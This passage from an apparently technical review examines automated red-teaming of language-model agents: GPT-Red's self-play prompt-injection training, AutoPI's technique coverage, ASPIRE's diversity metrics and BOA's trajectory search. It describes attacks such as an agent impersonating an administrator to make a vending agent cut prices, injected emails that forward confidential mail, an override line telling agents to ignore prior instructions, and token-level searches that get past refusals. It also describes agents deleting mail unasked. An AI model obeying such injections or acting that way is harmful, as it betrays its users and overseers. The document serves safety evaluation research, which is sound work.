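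HarmAug-Guard, which supplied DialTree's rewards, makes many mistakes. On one benchmark it flagged 27% of harmless requests as harmful. Guo and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as a separate judge in the final test, where an attacker that had only learned to fool HarmAug-Guard would probably have scored badly. Three of the researchers also rated 132 exchanges from 30 conversations, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure includes exchanges in which the target plainly refused, so it does not measure how many of the claimed successes people would reject.

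In LLaVAShield, GPT-4o both guided the search and scored the results. When scoring, it saw only the target's replies, so an alarming message from the attacker could not raise the score directly. Three safety analysts then labeled the 756 conversations that Huang, Peng and colleagues kept. The test portion of the finished collection has 170 conversations with a malicious user, and in 41 of these the target's replies are labeled "safe". The researchers may have rewritten some of those replies to serve as safe examples. If they rewrote none of them, about a quarter of the conversations kept from the search were false alarms.

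CompanionSafe checked its judge most thoroughly. Liao and colleagues compared three possible judges with human labels on 390 conversations and chose Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 18.7% as unsafe, compared with 17.3% for people. For the simulated user, they chose the model that produced the most failures out of four candidates. With the least effective candidate, the unsafe share was only 5.1%.

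## GPT-Red and AutoPI: trained attackers and the coverage of their finds

GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026, practiced on models that were learning to resist it, whereas DialTree's attacker practiced on one small model that never changed. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to test its models and to supply attacks for training the next ones.

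GPT-Red specializes in *prompt injection*, which means giving a model text that makes it follow instructions its developer or user would not want. In a direct injection, the user types the text to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page, a file or an email. For instance, someone could attack the office agent from the earlier examples by sending an email with instructions to forward confidential mail.

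### Training the attacker and its defenders together

Each training environment gives a *defender* (a target that is also learning) an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code. It also specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It can rewrite an email that the defender will read, for example, but not the mail software or the defender's standing instructions. Success might mean that the defender deletes a folder or sends a password to an outside server. A round of training then goes as follows:

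1. The training program picks an environment and one of several defenders.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sometimes sees everything the defender did after meeting the attack, and often how likely the defender was to write each word. It revises the attack and tries again.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the environment's rules, and these earn nothing.
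4. The defender continues its task from the point where it meets the attack.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes its own task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to complete its task because a model that refused to do anything would resist every attack.

In the second step, GPT-Red searches within a single rollout. Wallace and colleagues tested this approach with an attacker that had no special training. With the same number of queries to the defender, the attacker succeeded more often when it could revise one attack in sequence than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

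Self-play trains the attacker and the defenders together. When the defenders learned to block one kind of attack, the attacker's success rate dropped until it found another kind. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

In self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, much as the trained questioners in earlier studies did. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, an attack that beat one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weakness.

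### What GPT-Red achieved

GPT-Red's best-known result is a comparison with human red-teamers (testers who play the attacker), who had written indirect injections for a public competition in 2025. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, and had GPT-Red attack an older model, GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

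Some of this advantage probably comes from being able to test and revise attacks. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, so the test did not measure the ability to invent new ones. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

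A second test used a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red first practiced on a close simulation of the agent, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator, and achieved all three goals.

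GPT-Red could make its mistakes in the simulation, where nobody would notice them. The live attack then showed that the failures also occurred outside the simulation, but it covered only three goals against one agent, which is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere. The attack would also be harder for someone without an accurate simulation.

### When the attacker has trained the defender

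OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it against the same attacker in environments that were new to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of this model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

Suppose there are ten techniques for injecting instructions, each of which works half the time, and an attacker uses only three of them. Training a model against this attacker might cut the success rate of those three to 0.05% and leave the other seven unchanged. The attacker would then succeed 0.05% of the time, while a new one that used all ten equally would succeed about 35% of the time. Real training usually also protects against some techniques it did not include, but the first attacker's success rate doesn't measure that wider protection.

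Harder tests of GPT-5.6 gave much higher failure rates. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's indirect injections by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding from its training on injections. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Some of the failures may be grading errors, and the stronger half is difficult by design, so these figures do not estimate everyday risk either. After a correction for one grading error, GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, but those attacks targeted older models.

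Training on a narrow set of attacks can even make a model worse at resisting others. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a result from work on ReTA, a defense against prompt injection. Adding training attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AUTOPI* also cites Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which an adaptive attacker that could choose its techniques succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, but one restricted to a single technique succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

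OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that nobody else can use it to attack real systems. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the 84% and 0.05% tests or trying GPT-Red on other companies' models. They can test GPT-5.6 with their own attackers, but a different result would not show that OpenAI's was wrong, because the two tests would measure resistance to different attackers. OpenAI could release a large set of GPT-Red's attacks, but replaying old attacks does not show what an adaptive attacker would find.

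### Counting techniques instead of successes

Damianakis and Psounis published AutoPI in November 2026 with its code and the attacks it generated. They designed it to find many different ways to break a target, and they defined "different" using PIAtlas, their own taxonomy of prompt injections. PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of the attack's goal. Its six classes cover how the text is made to look like an instruction, its apparent source, how readable it is, the reasons offered for complying, the situation described and the form of response required. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

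The main test of AutoPI used AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles banking, travel, messages and office work. Each of its 949 scenarios combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checks whether the agent carried out that goal. In each scenario, AutoPI first tries AgentDojo's standard attack. An AI model then writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If these fail, a judge diagnoses why, and the model rewrites each injection up to three times. This allows up to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario, but AutoPI stops at the first success.

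*Technique coverage* is the share of techniques that succeed at least once in any scenario. Three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful injection, and a label counts if two agree. Each call receives only the injection's text, so AutoPI gets no credit for a technique it intended to use but didn't.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with several other attackers, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. These included Climbing the Hill, which was trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant models, and PIMiner, which had built a library of strategies beforehand. They also ran a simpler version of AutoPI that only rewrites AgentDojo's standard attack.

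| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Scenarios with a success | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack | No | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | No | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

In the success-rate comparison, no attacker used more compute than the full version of AutoPI. The coverage figures for the two trained attackers come from longer runs, which should have increased their coverage.

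The attacker with the widest coverage thus had the lowest success rate. The two versions of AutoPI show this trade-off most clearly because they share the same software. The version that rewrites one attack found all 20 of its techniques within 100 attempts. The full version found 24 within 100 attempts and 31 by attempt 529.

### How attackers settle on a few techniques

The other attackers relied heavily on techniques that had already worked. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successful attacks.

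OpenAI described this problem in 2024, writing in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. That year, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues described one remedy in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, which was to reward an attacker for varying its style as well as for succeeding. Such rewards are easy to exploit if they measure differences in wording. Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding from work on RL-Hammer, another trained attacker, that attackers can look more varied by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant openings. Neither change would count as a new technique in PIAtlas.

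Scoring attacks against a taxonomy creates a different problem, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in two ways. When they compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI still led, but narrowly, with 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4. The lead was wider (26.0 to 20.8) in a larger sample that left out scenarios where the standard attack already worked.

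They then measured variety without the taxonomy, using two AI models that place texts with similar meanings close together. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's under one model and more varied under the other. AutoPI led under both only when they left out the scenarios that the standard attack could break. AutoPI does seem to find more varied attacks, but its lead is smaller than the count of 31 techniques to 22 suggests.

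The number of techniques covered also depends on how many an attacker combines in one injection. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, a successful PIMiner injection combined about five techniques, while a successful AutoPI injection combined fewer than two. In samples of eight successful injections each, PIMiner therefore covered 16.9 techniques on average and AutoPI covered 8.8.

All the attackers had few successes against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant model. AutoPI succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, and the standard attack alone had succeeded in 4. AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes, compared with four for Climbing the Hill and one for AutoDojo, another attacker in the comparison. Damianakis and Psounis describe this as 25% to 400% more coverage, but with so few successes, one more or less could change the comparison a lot.

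This kind of coverage counts the techniques that worked, not the ones the attacker tried, so it is easy to misread. Of the 34 techniques in the taxonomy, AutoPI found only 9 that worked on Haiku. It went through the whole taxonomy in the 91 scenarios where it never succeeded, so the low count is good news about Haiku. An attacker that tried only those nine techniques would get the same score, but its result would not show whether Haiku resists the other 25. Testers therefore need to report both which techniques they tried and which ones worked.

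Damianakis and Psounis expect wider coverage to provide better training data, since a defender can only learn from the attacks it sees. They did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so their experiments do not test this.

### How evenly the finds are spread

Coverage counts a technique the same whether it succeeds once or a thousand times, so *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) also measures how evenly the finds are spread. ASPIRE searches for prompt injections that work on a given agent. It describes each test by its harmful consequence, the method of injection and the place where the agent encounters the injected text. Each distinct combination of these that succeeds at least once counts as one find.

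If a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the finds falls in category *k*, and there are *K* categories, the *normalized entropy* is

*H* = −(Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*) / ln *K*

The measure is 0 when all finds are in one category and 1 when they are spread evenly across all categories. He et al. also calculate the Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two finds picked at random belong to different categories.

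Suppose one search makes 100 finds that split 97, 1, 1 and 1 over four categories. The large category contributes 0.97 × 0.030 ≈ 0.030 to the sum, and each small one contributes 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.046. The total is about 0.168, and dividing it by ln 4 ≈ 1.386 gives 0.12. A second search makes 25 finds in each category.

| Finds per category | Category coverage | Normalized entropy | Chance that two finds differ |
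|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.12 | 6% |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 1 | 76% |

The entropy also depends on the list of categories. If the list had 12 categories instead of four, and the second search had found nothing in the added eight, its score would fall from 1 to ln 4 / ln 12 ≈ 0.56 with the same finds.

He and colleagues ran ASPIRE with four different AI models as the attacker. All four spread their finds about equally well over injection methods, with entropies of 0.77 to 0.79. For harmful consequences, the entropy was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash but only 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose attacks led to a narrower range of harm. An entropy is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which categories it covers.

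ASPIRE normally combines two AI experts: one looks for new kinds of failure, and the other follows up on promising ones. He et al. also tested each expert alone. The exploring expert made 81 distinct finds, and 40.0% of its tests succeeded. The follow-up expert had a slightly higher success rate, 45.5%, but made only 24 finds, partly because it was limited to ideas from an initial look at the agent's tools. Together they made 96 finds with a success rate of 52.4%, though the pair may have run more tests than either expert alone.

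Defenses can also rank differently by success rate than by the share of distinct finds they eliminate. He and colleagues added three existing defenses to the target. On AgentDojo, PI-Guard reduced ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON only reduced it to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON eliminated 18.8% of the distinct finds, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. A developer who looked only at the success rate would probably choose PI-Guard, although it leaves more kinds of failure than MELON does.

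### Estimating what is still missing

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined how coverage grows as a search continues, using personal assistants that keep instructions and memories in files between sessions. They tested two stages of an attack separately: planting harmful text in those files, and getting an assistant to act on text already planted there. They combined 9 kinds of risk with 12 attack strategies to get 108 pairings. An unguided generator tends to return to familiar pairings, so they gave theirs a running count of the pairings used and told it to favor the neglected ones.

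The first 500 successful attacks covered every risk and every strategy. They also covered more than 95 of the 108 pairings for acting on planted text, and more than 65 for planting it. Coverage kept growing after that, but more slowly.

A curve may level off because the search has found nearly everything it can, or only because the grid is almost full. A finer grid takes longer to fill. Li, Hu and colleagues also recorded which of five kinds of file held the planted text. Dividing each of the 108 pairings by stage and kind of file gives 1,080 cells, and 500 attacks could fill fewer than half of them.

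The Good–Turing estimate can measure what is missing without using a grid. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet seen. *Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Marcel Böhme, 2018) applies it to software, treating kinds of program behaviour as species.

Suppose a tester does 200 independent runs with the email agent, and 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. To see why, pick one of the 200 runs at random and imagine that it came last. It would have shown a new kind only if no other run showed the same one, and this is true of 12 of the 200 runs. (The example assumes that each run shows at most one kind of failure.)

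The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds are missing or how harmful they are. There could be 60 missing kinds that each occur in 0.1% of runs, or 6,000 that each occur in 0.001%.

Most of the searches described so far break the assumption that runs are independent and follow the same procedure. For example, if the tester reproduces each of the 12 failures once, no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero even though the extra runs tried nothing new.

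A search that favors neglected categories can cause the opposite error. It may find many kinds once and move on, so the estimate stays high even when few kinds are left. To avoid both errors, a tester can freeze the attacker after the search and do a new set of independent runs. The estimate then applies to that attacker, not to other attackers or ordinary users.

### Gaps behind full coverage

Programmers have used coverage for decades, but even 100% can be misleading. *Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Paul and Holmes (2026) examined ten popular Java libraries, most of them thoroughly tested, in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*. They used a language model to list the documented behaviours of each method (a small unit of a program) and check whether any test verified each behaviour. Of the methods with 100% line coverage, 38.2% had at least one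 untested behaviour.

One of these methods returns an empty list and is documented to return the same list object every time. The only test runs every line of the method and checks that the list is empty. If a programmer changed the method to create a new list on each call, the test would still pass, but programs that rely on getting the same object could break.

The 38.2% may be somewhat too high. Paul and Holmes checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 71% of the gaps their tool had flagged were real. After correcting for this, they concluded that at least 17.5% of the behaviours they had extracted were untested. Five of the gaps pointed to inconsistencies in the libraries, and the developers fixed all five.

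The mutation score, a stricter measure of testing, has the same weakness. It is the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests catch. Even among methods with a perfect score, 29.6% had an untested behaviour. Both measures start from the code, so neither can show that a documented behaviour went untested.

A category can also contain more than one kind of failure. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. They divided the needle's possible starting positions, each described by two angles and a depth, into a grid. A systematic search could reach every cell without finding all the ways the robot could behave within a cell. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining systematic search with random and targeted searches.

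The categories of a prompt-injection taxonomy are much less precise than angles and depths. AutoPI counts a technique as covered after it succeeds once, with one wording in one scenario. If a developer trains the model to resist that wording, the technique may still work with another. AutoPI's successes against Qwen3.6-35B cover 91% of the techniques in PIAtlas but only 59% of the sub-techniques, and a finer division would probably show more gaps.

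## BOA: searching an agent's own likely action sequences

DialTree, GPT-Red and AutoPI all change what the target reads. But an agent can also behave differently when it reads exactly the same thing, because it chooses its words partly at random. Asked to tidy an inbox, the office agent might suggest deletions in 19 runs and delete the mail without asking in the twentieth. Lin and colleagues built BOA to search for rare runs like that one. They fix the user's request, the tools and the contents of the mailbox, then search over the agent's possible outputs to find out what it could do in this situation under its normal settings, and how likely it is to do it.

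The fixed task may still contain an attack, such as an email with planted instructions, but BOA doesn't improve the attack. Adaptive stress testing is hard to use on conversations mainly because the probabilities it needs are missing. BOA avoids this problem because a language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next.

Many safety tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has one answer. Companies usually deploy agents with some randomness. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that greedy tests can therefore miss harmful answers that users will see. An answer with a probability of 1% might never appear under greedy decoding, but it has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 random runs.

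### Which trajectories are likely enough

Lin and colleagues describe a test by its *deployment configuration*, which has six parts: the model, the decoding strategy (the rules for picking each token), the prompt, the environment (the tools and the results they return), the judge and a *likelihood budget*, ε. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the agent writes in it. Lin and colleagues assume that the same tool call always gets the same result, so tool results don't affect this product.

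Even ordinary trajectories have tiny probabilities if they are long. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a trajectory of 100 tokens would have a probability of 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.000027. A fixed cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would exclude it, although nothing about it is unusual. BOA therefore uses a cutoff that falls with the number of tokens, *n*:

τ(*n*) = ε · *L<sub>n</sub>*

Here *L<sub>n</sub>* is the average probability of the first *n* tokens in trajectories that the agent produces at random, counting only trajectories with at least *n* tokens. If all trajectories are that long, *L<sub>n</sub>* is also the chance that two independent runs start with the same *n* tokens. A trajectory is *in budget* if its probability is at least τ for its length. The *safety score* is then

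*S* = (total probability of safe in-budget trajectories) / (total probability of all in-budget trajectories)

Suppose the office agent has 13 possible trajectories, all of the same length, and ε is 0.1.

| What the agent does | Probability | Verdict | In budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists suggested deletions and waits | 0.60 | Safe | Yes |
| Asks which folders matter | 0.25 | Safe | Yes |
| Deletes old mail without asking | 0.05 | Unsafe | Yes |
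| Ten other trajectories | 0.01 each | Unknown | No |

*L<sub>n</sub>* is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.05² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.426, so the cutoff is 0.0426 and only the first three trajectories are in budget. The safety score is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. Ten ordinary runs would miss the unsafe trajectory about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60), and sixty would miss it about 5% of the time. Searching is therefore better than rerunning the agent only if the search takes little compute or the failure is much rarer than this.

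The score can change a lot with ε. If ε were 0.2, the cutoff would rise to about 0.085, the unsafe trajectory would no longer count, and the score would be a perfect 1. If ε were 0.02, the ten rare trajectories would count too, and the score could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. Lin and colleagues don't report the ε they used for their agents, which makes their scores hard to interpret or reproduce.

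It is also easy to mistake ε for a frequency, when it is actually multiplied by *L<sub>n</sub>* to set the cutoff for a single answer's probability. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) had already used this cutoff in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* to search for *jailbreaks*, answers in which a chatbot complies with a request it should refuse. They set ε to 1 in 10,000 and described this as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 answers. But if *L<sub>n</sub>* were 0.000027, as for the 100-token example, a single answer with a probability of about 3 in a billion could be in budget. Many such answers together could still add up to a noticeable failure rate, but we can't tell from ε whether they do.

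### From single answers to whole interactions

In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues defined the *jailbreak oracle problem* as determining whether a model has any harmful answer to a given prompt with a probability above a set threshold. The first version of BOA starts by sampling ten answers in the ordinary way, since some prompts produce a jailbreak easily. If all ten are harmless, it searches the tree of possible answers one token at a time, continuing from the partial answers that a judge rates as most promising.

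To rate a partial answer, BOA generates several continuations and averages their scores. Models tend to refuse in their first few words, so choosing tokens by their normal probabilities would mostly produce refusals. For the first 20 tokens, BOA instead gives an equal chance to every token that keeps the answer within budget. After that, it uses the model's own probabilities to keep the text coherent.

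Searching one token at a time is too slow for agents. One turn can take hundreds of tokens, and a search that stopped to judge each one would run out of time before the agent called a tool. The agent version of BOA instead adds *chunks* of four tokens, with at most ten alternative chunks at each point. It stops 50 times in a 200-token turn instead of 200 times.

The chunks form a tree for each turn. Near the root, BOA favors trying many different openings. Beyond a set depth, it favors branches that look likely to become unsafe, even if the agent would rarely take them. It drops branches whose probability is too low, but the paper's text and published algorithm differ on the cutoff. The text uses τ(*n*), while the algorithm compares a chunk's weight directly with ε, which would be much stricter for long trajectories.

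When the agent finishes a turn, the judge scores it. If the search runs out of budget partway through, BOA runs several continuations from that point and averages their scores. BOA then passes the scores back toward the root, weighting each branch by its probability. For example, if one branch has 80% of the probability and a score of 1, and the other has 20% and a score of 0.5, the point where they split gets 0.9.

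A second tree connects the turns. BOA samples the safe trajectories from a completed turn, runs their tool calls in the environment, and starts a new chunk tree from each result. It explores the second tree level by level, then passes the scores back through it to give the opening request a score for the whole interaction.

Different paths often start the same way, so BOA stores the judge's scores and reuses them. It also sends work to the model and the judge in batches. In the 2025 version, these two changes and a quick filter for obvious refusals raised the number of answers judged per prompt from about 990 to 9,700. The filter nearly tripled the number, batching multiplied it by about 2.5, and reusing scores added another 30%.

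### Scores for four agents

Lin and colleagues tested BOA on tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, which covers eight categories of risk. The four open models they used were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. They ran each model once per task with greedy decoding, then picked a mix of tasks on which all four models were safe, all four were unsafe, or the models differed. They report 72 tasks, but they describe selecting six from each category, which gives only 48. BOA had up to 600 seconds per task.

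Qwen2.5 32B had the highest mean safety score, 0.53, followed by Llama 3.1 70B with 0.52. On the tasks with mixed greedy results, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18. These averages depend on how many tasks of each kind the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence of safety in ordinary use. The tasks that every model had passed under greedy decoding are more informative. Even the 70B model scored only 0.88 on these, so BOA found unsafe behavior that the greedy test had missed.

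Lin and colleagues also used seven prompt-injection cases to compare defenses and attacks. One defense tells the agent not to trust instructions from outside sources, and the other, called the sandwich defense, adds more general safety rules. To vary the attack, they removed only a line telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

| Model | No defense | Specific defense | Sandwich defense | No defense, override line removed |
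|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

With seven cases, a change from fully safe to fully unsafe in one case moves the mean by 0.14. The sandwich defense seems to make Llama 3.1 8B slightly less safe, but the difference is only half that. The specific defense's gains on the two smaller models are equivalent to at least three cases changing from fully unsafe to fully safe, which is better evidence, though the test is still very small.

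Removing the override line made the attack stronger on all four models. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognize such lines, while a plain instruction looks like ordinary tool output. That is plausible, but the tests used the same seven cases for all four models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

### Would ordinary sampling have done as well?

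Lin and colleagues write that BOA finds unsafe behavior that both greedy and sampled evaluations miss, but for agents they compared it only with greedy decoding. They could have tested the claim about sampling with little extra compute, since they estimate that BOA used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs for most models.

| Model | Tokens per task | Time per task | Largest possible share of searches that took the full 600 seconds |
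|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 s | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 s | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 s | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 s | 32% |

The last column follows from the average times. For example, if more than 60% of the searches on Llama 3.1 8B had taken 600 seconds, their average would have been above 358 seconds. At these speeds, running 72 tasks on each of the four models, one after another, would take about 16 hours.

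The 1,100 tokens for Llama 3.1 70B are surprisingly few. BOA generates five 100-token continuations to score each point in the tree, so 1,100 tokens would be enough to score only about two points. If the table leaves out these continuations, the actual token count is higher than the one listed.

For chatbots, the 2025 study by Lin and colleagues did compare BOA fairly with ordinary sampling, letting both process the same number of tokens. They tested eight models on 128 harmful requests, and BOA found jailbreaks for more requests on every model. It succeeded on 31 requests against 15 for ordinary sampling on Llama 3.1 8B, and 27 against 18 on Qwen 3 8B. On five of the other models, it gained only three or four requests.

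Those small gains could be due to mistakes by the judge. BOA had the judge assess about 9,700 answers per prompt. If it wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would report at least one false jailbreak for about 62% of prompts. The real error rate must be lower, since most models had far fewer reported jailbreaks than that, but even a much lower rate could account for three or four.

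The choice of judge adds to this concern. Lin and colleagues tried several models and picked a small one, Qwen2.5 3B, because BOA found the most jailbreaks with it. The higher count could mean that this judge guides the search better or that it raises more false alarms. People would need to check a sample of the reported jailbreaks to tell which.

Comparisons with greedy decoding make a search look better than it should. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues tested greedy decoding and BOA on attack prompts that the TAP method had written for Qwen 3. Greedy decoding produced jailbreaks for 13% of the prompts, and BOA found jailbreaks for 47%. The difference is strong evidence against relying on one greedy answer, but repeated sampling might have closed much of the gap.

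### What an unfinished search can prove

If BOA runs out of time without finding a witness, the agent may still be unsafe. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 study, calling BOA "a falsification tool rather than a formal verifier".

Timeouts were common in that study. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found jailbreaks for 31 of the 128 requests, ran out of time on 89, and finished without finding any for the other 8. On the 70B model, it finished without finding any for 58. The smaller model had more plausible tokens to choose from at each step, about 2.33 on average compared with 1.77. BOA reached a depth of 23 tokens on the smaller model and 17 on the larger one, which gives very roughly 280 million paths for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger.

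Lin and colleagues don't say how many of the agent searches timed out. Even a search that finished early may have missed in-budget trajectories, because BOA considers at most ten chunks at each point and continues only a sample of trajectories into the next turn. Qwen2.5 32B got perfect scores with either defense because BOA found no unsafe trajectory, but one may still exist.

The continuations used for scoring can miss failures too. If 1 in 20 continuations from some point is unsafe, all five sampled there will be safe about 77% of the time. Each continuation is also only 100 tokens long, while a turn can be several hundred, so some will stop before the agent takes an unsafe action.

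An unfinished search can still give reliable limits on the failure rate if it tracks how much probability it has covered. Two different trajectories cannot happen in the same run, so the probabilities of the unsafe ones found so far add up to a minimum failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study rare harmful answers. Its search follows patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with harm. If those patterns are a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the minimum remains valid.

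With a budget of 1,000 tokens, this search found harmful answers to all four test prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced about 11 to 95 answers per test, none harmful. The minimum probabilities ranged from about 1 in a million down to 10<sup>−34</sup>, depending on the prompt and settings. A failure with a probability of 10<sup>−34</sup> would almost certainly never happen, even if a billion people each sent the prompt a billion times. The true rate may be much higher than the minimum, but the search can't show that it is.

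*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit as well. It always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and it tracks the total probability of answers it has confirmed as safe, answers it has confirmed as unsafe, and answers still unresolved. The true probability of a safe answer is at least the safe total and at most the sum of the safe and unresolved totals.

In BEAVER's worked example, a toy model writes computer commands in response to a request to list some files. After eight calls to the model, BEAVER has confirmed that 58% of the probability is safe and that 9% is unsafe because it leads to deleting files. The other 33% is unresolved, so the probability that the model is safe is between 58% and 91%. Dividing the safe probability by all the resolved probability, as BOA's definition does with in-budget trajectories, would give a score of 0.58/0.67, or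 about 0.87. That score doesn't show that a third of the probability is unexplored. For the office agent, which scored 0.94, BEAVER's method would give a safe probability between 0.85 and 0.95.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches a given level of detail with fewer model calls than BEAVER's. But BEAVER examines likely answers first even when they are obviously harmless, so it isn't necessarily the quickest way to find a failure. BOA prioritizes suspicious branches, so it should find a rare failure sooner if the judge guides it well, but it leaves more of the likely answers unexamined.

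One experiment compared BEAVER with sampling on prompts designed to bring out toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the model gave an unsafe answer more than 10% of the time. BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did, with fewer calls to the model. For insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many.

The sampling method in this comparison was unusually weak, however. It added up the probabilities of the different answers it had seen, without counting how often unsafe answers occurred. BEAVER's results show that, on three of the five models, at least 61% to 76% of the toxicity-test answers were unsafe on average. The sampling budget allowed about 78 answers of the maximum length, and a tester who simply counted the toxic ones could easily show that most of these prompts failed more than 10% of the time. BEAVER's advantage is that its limits are certain,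 while counting gives a result with, say, 95% confidence.

Certainty takes a lot of computation even for short answers, and an agent's trajectory can be many times longer. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on code and toxicity, where answers had at most 32 tokens, and still couldn't classify 120 to 161 of the 300 code prompts, depending on the model.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) makes exhaustive checking easier by considering only a limited number of the most likely tokens at each step. The guarantee then covers only this smaller tree, so it excludes failures that start with a less likely token.

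### Two versions of the safety score

Lin and colleagues define the safety score as a share of probability, but when they describe their experiments, they call it the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. These two measures can be very different. In the office example, two of the three in-budget trajectories are safe, so the fraction is 0.67, while the probability-weighted score is 0.94.

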